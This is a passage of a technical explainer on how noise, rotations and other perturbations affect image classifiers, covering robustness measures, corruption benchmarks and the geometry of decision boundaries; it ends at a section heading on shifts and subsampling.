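# How noise, rotation and other input perturbations affect image classifiers, and what training on perturbed images changes

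## What counts as a perturbation, and how is robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "dog", "truck" or "the digit 7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. They are usually accurate on new pictures similar to those in the collection. But the pictures they receive in use often differ somewhat, because the room is dark and the sensor adds noise, the camera sits at an angle, a website compresses the file, or someone alters the pixels on purpose. A perturbation is any change of this kind made to a picture before the classifier receives it. A classifier is robust to a perturbation if its accuracy on the altered pictures stays close to its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

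Robustness can be measured as a classifier's error rate on perturbations chosen at random or on perturbations chosen by an adversary. These two rates can be very different, and published results that seem to contradict each other often measure different ones.

### Images, scores and training

For a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes files that store each 32 by 32 colour picture as 3,072 values, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue, in that order. Researchers usually divide the raw values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and quoted noise strengths normally assume that scale. Each picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a perturbation is an arrow from that point to another.

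The classifier turns the list into one score per category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. The simplest version multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the products, and then adds a constant for the category. Johnson (2022) uses a 2 by 2 picture with raw values 56, 231, 24 and 2. With the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 for "cat", the sum before adding the constant is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 = −97.9. "Dog" and "ship" have their own weights. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums with a simple non-linear step between them, but it still takes in 3,072 numbers and produces ten scores. The decision boundary, where the answer switches, consists of the inputs at which the top two scores tie.

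Training sets the network's weights. University of Washington's *Lecture 3* divides this into two steps. The first is to define a loss, a number that is high when the scores favour wrong categories, and the second is to find weights that make the loss small over the training pictures. The software computes how to adjust each weight slightly to lower the loss on a handful of pictures, makes the adjustment, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss covers only the training pictures, so how the network behaves on a tilted or grainy picture depends on its structure and on whatever variety the training set contained.

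Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck", 10,000 of them reserved for testing. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers.

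### Changing pixel values

Gaussian noise of strength σ adds a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 lands between 0.4 and 0.6 about two thirds of the time. Code usually clips values below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit, so the noise in very dark and very bright pictures is slightly weaker than σ.

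Salt-and-pepper noise sets a random minority of pixel values to 0 or 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its colour version, impulse noise, treats the red, green and blue values separately, which produces coloured specks. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with no randomness. In Gaussian blur the weights shrink with distance, while defocus blur averages over a disc, roughly as an unfocused lens does.

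### Moving pixels

Rotations, shifts and skews are rules for coordinates. Put the origin at the centre of the picture and let (u, v) be the position of a pixel. An affine transformation, the family that contains all of these, sends it to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=A\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta_u\\\delta_v\end{pmatrix}$$

where δu and δv are the shift in pixels. For a pure shift, A is the identity matrix. For rotation by an angle θ, vertical skew by a factor c, and rescaling, A is respectively

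$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\c&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}s_u&0\\0&s_v\end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating an image by 30° moves a pixel that starts 10 pixels right of the centre to (8.66, 5.00), a distance of about 5.2 pixels. A pixel that starts one pixel from the centre moves only about half a pixel. The skew matrix with c = 0.2 slides each column up or down by a fifth of its distance from the vertical centre line, so horizontal strokes tilt while vertical ones stay upright.

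Papers use different conventions for rotations and shifts, which can mislead a reader who compares them. *Transform-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification and Search* (2019) writes coordinates as rows instead of columns, which moves the minus sign in the rotation matrix without changing the rotation. The order in which rotation and shift are applied matters more. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate first and then shift, so a 30° rotation with a shift of 3 pixels to the right moves the centre pixel to (3, 0). Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, shifts first and rotates last, so the same settings move it to (2.60, 1.50).

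After such a transformation, the new positions rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid, so both works use bilinear interpolation. This takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which softens the image slightly. Rotation also leaves empty corners, which both works fill with black. The fill is invisible on MNIST, where the background is already black, but it adds dark wedges to photographs.

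### The size of a perturbation

Subtract the original list of numbers from the altered one and call the differences d₁ to dₙ. Two measures of their size are standard:

$$L_2=\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_n^2},\qquad L_\infty=\max_i|d_i|$$

L2 is the straight-line distance between two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image with n values produces a perturbation with an L2 size of about σ√n, because the squared changes average σ².

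These measures suit noise much better than they suit movement. Take a 5 by 5 picture of a white line on black, and shift it one pixel to the right:

```
original       shifted        difference
0 0 1 0 0      0 0 0 1 0      0 0 -1 1 0
0 0 1 0 0      0 0 0 1 0      0 0 -1 1 0
0 0 1 0 0      0 0 0 1 0      0 0 -1 1 0
0 0 1 0 0      0 0 0 1 0      0 0 -1 1 0
0 0 1 0 0      0 0 0 1 0      0 0 -1 1 0
```

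The shift changes ten values by 1 each, so its L2 size is √10, about 3.16, and its L∞ size is 1, the largest possible. Erasing the line changes only five values, for an L2 size of 2.24, so by this measure removing the picture's content is a smaller change than moving it sideways. Gaussian noise of strength 0.1 on the same grid has an L2 size of about 0.5. The shift's L2 size is so large because the line has sharp edges. If the picture were instead a smooth ramp, starting at black on the left and brightening by 0.1 per column, the same shift would have an L2 size of only 0.45.

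Engstrom and colleagues point out that images with close pixel values look similar, but so can images whose pixel values are far apart. Maji and Gan (2024) call whole-image distances "very unintuitive", and their lecture slides show three differently altered pictures at the same L2 distance from one original.

For this reason, researchers usually limit spatial transformations by their settings rather than by L2 or L∞. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the picture, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Barbany Mayor adds skews of up to 20° and rescaling by factors from 0.6 to 1.4. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) instead sets no limit and looks for the smallest transformation that produces an error. The equivalent for pixel changes is the boundary distance, the length of the smallest perturbation that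 changes the answer for a given picture.

### Random-case and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a classifier faces four pictures, each of which may arrive at any of five angles:

| Picture | −20° | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| C | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| D | right | wrong | right | right | right |

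The classifier's clean accuracy, measured on the unrotated pictures, is 100%. If the angle is chosen at random, the classifier is right on 17 of the 20 combinations of picture and angle, so its random-case accuracy is 85%. If an opponent chooses the worst angle for each picture, only picture A is still classified correctly, and worst-case accuracy is 25%. The opponent has to choose separately for each picture to get accuracy this low, because no single angle applied to all four brings it below 75%.

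Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, distinguish random-case from worst-case accuracy using the error set, which is all the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Random-case accuracy is the probability that a randomly perturbed picture falls outside that set, so it depends on how much of the neighbourhood around a picture is misclassified. Worst-case accuracy at a given size limit is the share of clean pictures with no point of the set within that distance, so even one misclassified point within the limit counts against a picture.

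Measuring worst-case accuracy requires a search, which can miss the most harmful perturbation. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues try every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 per picture. Worst-of-k needs less computation because it tries only k random settings and keeps the most harmful. Ten tries will find an error about 89% of the time if one setting in five causes one, but will almost always miss it if only one in a thousand does. When a perturbation can change 3,072 pixel values separately, there are too many combinations for a grid, so the search follows the slope of the loss in the direction that increases it. A weak search of either kind makes a classifier look more robust than it is, so a reported worst-case accuracy is best read as an upper limit.

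### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training pictures under their original labels. Typically the software draws a fresh random change each time a picture comes up, so the network rarely meets exactly the same pixels twice. (Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a search for a change that harms the current model.)

The method assumes that the change is label-preserving, meaning that a noisy picture of a dog still shows a dog. Ford and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption about their test pictures, since an answer counts as an error only if the correct answer hasn't changed. The assumption has to be checked because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. For *MNIST-C*, a set of corrupted digits that includes skews, shifts, rescalings and rotations, Mu and Gilmer (2019) tuned the strength of each corruption to make classifiers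 less accurate without changing which digit people see, and inspected the results by eye. The assumption fails when a 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9, or when noise is strong enough to erase the picture.

### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

To compare how robust classifiers are, researchers need to perturb the same images in the same ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built two test sets for this from ImageNet's validation images.

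ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions in four groups. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, impulse noise, and shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete particles. The blur group imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera moving quickly towards the object. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changed brightness, and the digital group contains changed contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. ImageNet-C does not include rotation, shift or skew of the whole picture, so its scores do not measure robustness to them.

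Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of the validation set. The code library YAMLE contains an adaptation of the original program with these settings:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise σ, ImageNet-sized pictures | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise σ, 32 by 32 pictures | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
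| Impulse noise, share of values, ImageNet-sized | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Defocus blur, disc radius in pixels, ImageNet-sized | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Severity 5 noise on small images is weaker than severity 2 noise on large ones, so severity levels cannot be compared across datasets.

The headline score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

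$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The score is the classifier's average error on each corruption divided by AlexNet's, averaged over all 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for how difficult each corruption is. AlexNet's average error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, so a classifier with 44.3% error on both would score 50 for the noise and 78 for the brightness.

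A classifier can score low just because it had a lower error on clean images, so the relative version subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. For example, a network with 20% clean error and 65.1% error under Gaussian noise has an ordinary score of 73 for that corruption, which is better than AlexNet's 100. But the noise raises its error by 45.1 percentage points, the same increase AlexNet has from its clean error of 43.5%, so its relative score is 100.

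Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation) for tuning. The choice of test corruptions still affects the result. Three of the 15 terms in the mean corruption error are noise, so a method that helps only with noise can improve the overall score. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of a robustness estimate varies a lot with the corruptions in the benchmark, and proposes measuring how far robustness to one corruption goes along with robustness to another.

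ImageNet-P measures how steady a classifier's top answer is as a picture changes slightly. It turns each picture into sequences of more than 30 frames, covering ten types of perturbation. In most of them a small perturbation accumulates. For example, the picture slides one pixel at a time, or rotates, tilts, brightens or grows. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the top answer changes. If the answer over 31 frames goes from "dog" to "wolf" and back once, that is 2 flips in 30 steps, or 6.7%. The two noise sequences have no natural order, so for those ImageNet-P compares each noisy frame with the clean first one. The mean flip rate is the classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten types.

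The flip rate doesn't take the correct label into account, so a classifier that called every frame "wolf" would have a perfect flip rate. For this reason, the flip rate needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

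## Why does small random noise rarely change the prediction, and at what size does it begin to?

A classifier's scores change gradually as pixel values change, so a small enough perturbation cannot close the gap between the two highest scores. Random noise can be much larger than this without changing the prediction, because nearly all of it runs parallel to the decision boundary and only a small component points across it. A network's prediction can therefore stay the same under plainly visible noise but change under a deliberate perturbation one-twentieth as large.

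The size at which noise begins to change the prediction depends mostly on the image's distance from the classifier's decision boundary. Where the boundary is roughly flat, noise changes the prediction about 1% of the time when its strength σ reaches 0.43 times that distance.

### The margin bound

Take the score of the predicted class, subtract the score of one rival class, and call the gap g. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of L2 size, whichever way the perturbation points. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) A perturbation δ then leaves a gap of at least

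$$g(x+\delta)\ \ge\ g(x)-L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

which stays above zero as long as δ is shorter than g(x)/L. With a gap of 3 and L = 10, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can put the rival ahead, whether it comes from a noisy sensor or an attacker. If there are several rivals, the smallest of their ratios is the safe distance.

For a linear classifier the bound is exact. The gap is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights u equal to the difference between the two classes' weights, and L is the Euclidean length of u. If u = (0.3, −0.4) and the gap is 0.1, then L = 0.5 and the bound allows perturbations up to length 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Changing the two pixels by −0.12 and +0.16 is a perturbation of that length. It changes the gap by −0.036 − 0.064 = −0.1, to zero, which puts the image on the boundary.

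For a neural network, L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere, which can be far steeper than the slope near a given picture, so the bound is usually too cautious. L also depends on how pictures are preprocessed. Before a picture enters the network, software normally subtracts a constant from each pixel value and divides by another, and a smaller divisor magnifies every perturbation more. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) traced part of the noise sensitivity of CLIP networks, a family trained to match pictures with captions, to this step. CLIP's smallest divisor is 0.261, where many other networks use 0.5, which raises the bound on L by a factor of 1.91. When they fine-tuned one CLIP network on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, noise lowered its test accuracy by 10.2 percentage points with CLIP's divisors and by 5.0 points with 0.5.

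But the margin bound can't explain why noise is so often harmless. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of 0.55, which exceeds the safe distance of 0.3 in the first example. Yet this noise changes a typical pixel by less than three grey levels out of 255. The bound has to hold for every direction, including the worst one, and random noise rarely points in that direction.

### The flip probability at a flat boundary

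Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat and lies at distance D. Let a be the direction straight towards it, written as a list of numbers a₁ to a_d with Euclidean length 1, where d is the number of pixel values. Noise ε changes the answer exactly when it carries the picture further than D in that direction:

$$a_1\varepsilon_1+a_2\varepsilon_2+\dots+a_d\varepsilon_d>D$$

The left side is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too. Its mean is zero and its variance is σ²(a₁² + … + a_d²) = σ². The probability of a flip is therefore

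$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi(-D/\sigma)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For a picture with D = 0.23:

| Noise strength σ | D/σ | Chance that the answer flips | Typical length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.0002%, or 1 in 470,000 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1% | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 12.5% | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 32% | 27.7 |

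The flip probability rises steeply enough to look like it has a threshold, though it has none. Doubling σ from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the probability by about 5,000, while doubling σ again to 0.2 multiplies it by only 12. The formula gives a flip probability of 0.1% at σ = 0.32D, 1% at 0.43D and 10% at 0.78D. With one flat boundary, the probability never passes 50%, because half of all noise draws push the picture away from the boundary.

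Accuracy over a whole test set falls less abruptly because images lie at different distances from the decision boundary. If half had D = 0.1 and half had D = 0.5, noise with σ = 0.1 would change the prediction for 16% of the nearer images and almost none of the farther ones, or 8% overall.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) derives the same formula from the scores. For two classes, the probability that a linear classifier's prediction stays the same under noise is Φ(g/(σ‖u‖)), where g/‖u‖ is the distance to the boundary used in the margin bound. For a neural network, the paper replaces the weights u with the local slope of the score gap. This saves a lot of sampling, because estimating the probability directly takes about 10,000 noisy copies of each image on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The approximation becomes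 less accurate as σ grows and as the scores become more nonlinear.

### Why most of the noise does nothing

The noise has a length of about σ√d, where d is the number of pixel values, but d does not appear in the flip formula. In a space of many dimensions that length hardly varies. For a CIFAR-10 picture with σ = 0.1, it is 5.54, give or take 0.07. The part of the noise that points towards the boundary is only about σ, or 0.1, because the pixels' positive and negative contributions in that direction mostly cancel.

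A random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions is typically within about one degree of perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. In the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture, it is typically within about 0.15 degrees. Ford and colleagues describe the same fact with a sphere. Noisy copies of a picture lie close to the surface of a sphere centred on it, and a flat boundary cuts off a cap of that sphere. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so a boundary that cuts off even 1% of the surface must pass very near the centre.

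High dimension makes noise harmless relative to its length, but the flip rate depends only on D/σ, so a picture with more pixels is not necessarily safer at a given σ. Kim and colleagues tested a vision transformer (a network that cuts the picture into square patches) on pictures 224 pixels wide, and its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 60.9% under strong noise. The 384-pixel version had higher accuracy on clean pictures (84.2%) but lower accuracy on noisy ones (54.9%). They attribute this to shrinking, which averages neighbouring pixels and so cancels independent noise. Averaging a 16 by 16 block leaves 1/256 of the noise's variance.

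### The √d law

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives a law from this geometry. Suppose an image is moved forwards or backwards along a random direction until the prediction changes. If that direction makes an angle θ with the shortest line to a flat boundary, which has length D, the image moves a distance of D/|cos θ|. In d dimensions, |cos θ| is typically around 1/√d, so the distance is typically around √d times D. The multiple varies a lot between directions, because some run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away. For a flat boundary and many dimensions, the median multiple is 1.48√d.

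They also covered perturbations that are partly random. Pick m random directions, and let an adversary combine them freely but use nothing else. The direction straight to the boundary keeps about √(m/d) of its length when projected onto the space that those m directions span, so the adversary needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. For an ImageNet picture this gives:

| Random directions available | Length needed, as a multiple of D |
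|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 388 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 150 (0.1% of all dimensions) | 32 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 |
| all 150,528 | 1 |

Because of the square root, an adversary limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one that changes the prediction, and it may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues showed a similar effect with a less random set of directions, built from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A combination of these copies, too faint to see, made a network classify a photograph as a pineapple.

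To test the law on real networks, they measured both distances for 1,000 pictures per network and divided their ratio by √(d/m), so a perfect match gives 1. With m at 1% of the dimensions, the average for LeNet, a small early convolutional network, was 1.05 on MNIST and 1.10 on CIFAR-10. Two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, both averaged 1.04 on ImageNet. Every average was closer to 1 when m was larger. The smallest m tested was 1% of the dimensions, so the results support the law for partly random noise, but applying it to pure noise (m = 1) is an extrapolation.

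That extrapolation requires a flatter boundary. A boundary that curves around the picture with radius R is closer by about s²/(2R) at a sideways distance s. CIFAR-10 noise with σ = 0.1 moves the picture 5.54 sideways, so a boundary that curved equally in every direction with a radius of 67 would close a gap of 0.23 entirely. Such a boundary would look nearly flat in any two-dimensional drawing, because the whole space of possible CIFAR-10 pictures measures only 55 from corner to corner. Curvature in only a few directions shrinks the gap far less, because noise moves the picture by only about σ in each of them.

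The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues accordingly limits curvature. They measure it by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary from either side, at the point where the fit is worst, and taking one over the ball's radius. Their sufficient condition is

$$\text{curvature}\times D\ \le\ \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where ζ is a constant above 1 that approaches 1 when m is large. For pure noise on CIFAR-10, this means a ball with a radius of more than 15,000 times D. Nobody can easily check that directly in thousands of dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries instead. The boundaries looked almost straight except at junctions, where the regions of two rival classes meet. The condition allows junctions, since it applies to the boundary between each pair of classes separately.

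### Other kinds of random noise

How far the √d law applies depends on how evenly the noise spreads over directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covers the case where neighbouring pixels' noise values are correlated. A factor that depends on how much of the noise's energy lies along the direction to the boundary then replaces √d. If all the energy lay in 30 smooth patterns, and the boundary direction were a mixture of the same 30, the factor for a CIFAR-10 picture would be √30, or about 5.5, compared with 55 for evenly spread noise.

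They also give an extreme case in which a classifier uses only one pixel and uniform noise may change each pixel by up to some limit. The problem then has one dimension, so random noise is about as dangerous as the worst-case change of the same L∞ size. When the classifier instead depends on a typical direction in pixel space, which involves many pixels, random noise must again be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of order √d to change the prediction.

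The exact bell shape of the noise matters much less. Han and colleagues point out that the movement towards the boundary is a sum of thousands of small independent contributions, and such sums are close to normal whatever the distribution of the individual draws, provided no single pixel dominates. Franceschi and colleagues also relax the requirement that the boundary be smooth, which matters because many networks have boundaries made of flat pieces joined at creases. Their result holds if the boundary near the picture fits between two parallel planes that are close together.

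### From noise errors to adversarial perturbations

The flip formula also works in reverse. If a classifier with a flat boundary errs on a share μ of noisy copies, the boundary must lie at

$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

In an example from Ford and colleagues, a classifier with a 1% error rate under noise of σ = 0.1 has an error at distance 0.23 from the clean image. In three dimensions this would be unsurprising, because the noise has a typical length of 0.17. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same noise has a typical length of 5.54, so the error is more than twenty times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy image is. On this account, a modest error rate under noise is enough to explain small adversarial perturbations, without any strange pockets in the decision boundary.

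They tested the flat-boundary model on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Some were trained normally, some on noisy pictures, and one CIFAR-10 network was trained adversarially. For each test picture, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. The flat-boundary model predicts that this error lies 2.33σ away, and for most pictures the measured distance was close to that. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than the model predicted from its performance in noise.

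Such a search gives only upper limits on the distances, so the test is better at ruling out boundaries much further away than predicted than boundaries much closer. Two of their own examples show how much individual pictures vary:

- For a CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.04, they predicted an error at 0.081 and found one at 0.159. (The error rate they print, 0.21%, would actually predict 0.11. The 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%.)
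- For an ImageNet photograph of a panda at σ = 0.08, 0.1% of noisy copies came out as "miniature poodle". This predicts a poodle error at 0.246, and they found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong answer found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

If the boundary with "indri" were flat and at 0.024, the classifier would label 38% of those noisy copies "indri". Either noise of this strength often produces that label too, or the boundary bends away from the picture. The agreement on poodles applies to only one of the boundaries around the panda.

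### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

One part of the argument needs no assumption about flatness. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality concerns any set of points that random noise hits with a given probability. It states that the set whose surroundings catch the fewest other noisy points is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues apply it to the classifier's error set. If noise around a picture lands in that set with probability μ, below one half, then

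$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error}\ \le\ -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

for every classifier, however its boundary bends. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% lie within 0.40.

The right-hand side of the inequality matches the flat-boundary formula, but the left-hand side measures distance from noisy copies, not from the clean picture. These distances can differ greatly. For example, a classifier could get every CIFAR-10 image within 5.71 of a certain clean picture right and everything further away wrong. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside that radius. A typical noisy copy, 5.54 from the clean picture, would be only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, while the clean picture would be 5.71 from the nearest error. The inequality therefore proves that noisy pictures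 have errors close by, but not whether clean ones do. The evidence about clean pictures comes from measurements on actual networks.

Ford and colleagues also checked how close real networks come to this limit. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, searched for the nearest error to each copy, and took the median distance. For all five networks, the medians were close to the largest value the inequality permits, so errors could be only slightly farther from noisy pictures unless the networks also made fewer errors in noise. To keep a typical picture with σ = 0.6 noise at least 5 away from any error, a classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

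Other theorems apply similar reasoning to clean inputs, but assume idealised data. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) finds that, in that setting, an L2 attack of size about 1/√d can flip half the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses a result that even an accurate classifier has errors near many points when the data are spread over a high-dimensional sphere. It calls the result "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible", since real photographs may occupy a much more structured region than a sphere.

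### Many rival classes

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so noise may push an image across the boundary between the correct class and any of the 999 others. Adding the probabilities of crossing each boundary gives an upper limit on the probability that the prediction changes, because the sum counts noise draws that cross two boundaries twice. How often this happens depends on the angle between the two boundaries.

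When an image is near two decision boundaries, the flip rate depends on the angle between them. If each boundary is 0.23 away and the noise has σ = 0.1, the rate is 1.07% when the boundaries coincide, 2.13% when they meet at right angles, and 2.14% when they lie on opposite sides of the image. Han and colleagues express the exact rate for linear classifiers with any number of classes as a multivariate normal probability that depends on the angle between every pair of boundaries. In the networks they examined, the boundaries were far from perpendicular, so treating them as independent would give wrong rates.

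Having several boundaries also distorts the reverse calculation, which estimates distance from the error rate. Nine boundaries at right angles to each other, all at a distance of 0.23, would produce errors on 9.2% of noisy copies. If that rate were attributed to a single boundary, the estimated distance would be 0.13 instead of 0.23.

### Boundaries that bend

The most detailed recent measurements come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all the previous ones, up to 50 in total. They did this for ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70, each with and without adversarial training.

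In an ordinary ResNet-50, perturbations of length 0.25 left only 1.9% of pictures correctly classified along the first direction and 10.5% along the tenth. One flat boundary could not produce this, because every direction at right angles to the shortest perturbation runs parallel to the boundary. CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes, so there could be at most nine such directions if the boundaries were flat, assuming that each search finds the true shortest perturbation. The search found 50 for every picture, so the boundary must bend in these directions.

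Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions they had found and report that the boundary stayed close in those directions too. This finding needs some caution because they counted only boundary points where all pixel values were still valid. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions could give such a point. The boundary may be far away in the directions they left out.

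Their curvature measurements help explain why the flat model succeeds despite all this. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. The curvature was notably larger in adversarial directions than in random ones, where random noise mostly moves the image. The training method affected both distance and curvature more than the architecture did, and adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries.

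The directions in which the decision boundary curves still matter once noise is strong enough. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 0.7 within any 50 chosen dimensions, several times the distances at which the ordinary network's predictions changed along the directions found first. The formula that assumes a flat boundary therefore predicts the noise level at which errors begin better than it predicts how fast they increase afterwards. The test by Ford and colleagues is consistent with this, since it compared noise and distance only at the 1% error level.

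### Clipped pixel values and the MNIST exception

Clipping matters a great deal on MNIST, where most pixel values are already 0 or 1. It removes the negative half of the noise from a black pixel, so with σ = 0.3 the pixel brightens by 0.12 on average. Over 600 black pixels, this average brightening has an L2 size of about 2.9 and points in the same direction every time. The √d argument doesn't apply to this shift, because it relies on random changes cancelling out.

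Clipping also complicates measurement. Paiton and colleagues found that on MNIST, in spaces of only six adversarial directions, the ordinary network's boundary lay outside the valid pixel range 90% of the time. They also re-examined an earlier method that chooses perturbations at right angles to each other and then clips them. In 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations was still at right angles after clipping.

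MNIST also supplies the clearest case in which robustness to small worst-case perturbations and robustness to noise come apart. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a well-known adversarially trained one that resists small L∞ perturbations:

| MNIST test pictures | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
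| Pepper noise, strength 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise limited to 100 main patterns of variation | 63.3% | 47.1% |

The likely reason is that the adversarially trained network learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push any black pixel past it. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit and pushes about 5% of black pixels past the cut-off, which puts roughly 30 white specks on a background of 600 black pixels. Thresholding makes the network's scores change abruptly rather than gradually as a linear model's do, so its error rate under noise no longer tracks the distance to the decision boundary.

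The table's last row is also odd for the ordinary network. That row uses Gaussian noise, keeping only the part along the 100 patterns in which digits vary most. If the boundary were flat, removing part of the noise could not make it more harmful, yet accuracy dropped from 96.9% to 63.3%. The drop could come from the boundary curving along those patterns, from clipping, or from a difference in how the two kinds of noise were scaled.

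### Where errors begin in current networks

Paiton and colleagues measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and found that a perturbation of length 0.1 in the worst direction changed the prediction for slightly under half of the correctly classified pictures, so the median distance to the boundary is just over 0.1. By the flat-boundary formula, noise changes the prediction for the median picture 1% of the time when σ is about 0.04, or ten grey levels out of 255. This is also the mildest Gaussian noise setting for small pictures in the corruption benchmark's code.

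Networks for larger photographs often tolerate more noise. Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained ImageNet models on pictures with clearly visible noise, with σ drawn between 0.2 and 0.44. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 74.5% for a mid-sized vision transformer and from 78.4% to 30.5% for a much smaller one, both pretrained on extra data. The noise widened the gap between the two models from about 7 percentage points to 44.

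## Why can a small shift or rotation change the prediction?

Random noise is mostly harmless because its effects on the classifier's scores cancel out. A shift changes pixel values along edges within the picture, and the effects of these changes may not cancel, so the prediction stays the same only if the network's structure or training makes it insensitive to shifts. Engineers designed convolutional networks, long the standard type for images, partly to have this insensitivity, but the networks lose it because they repeatedly shrink the picture by discarding values. Rotation causes a further problem because rotating the picture doesn't simply rotate the output of a convolution, even when the network keeps every value.

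### Convolution follows a shift, but subsampling does not

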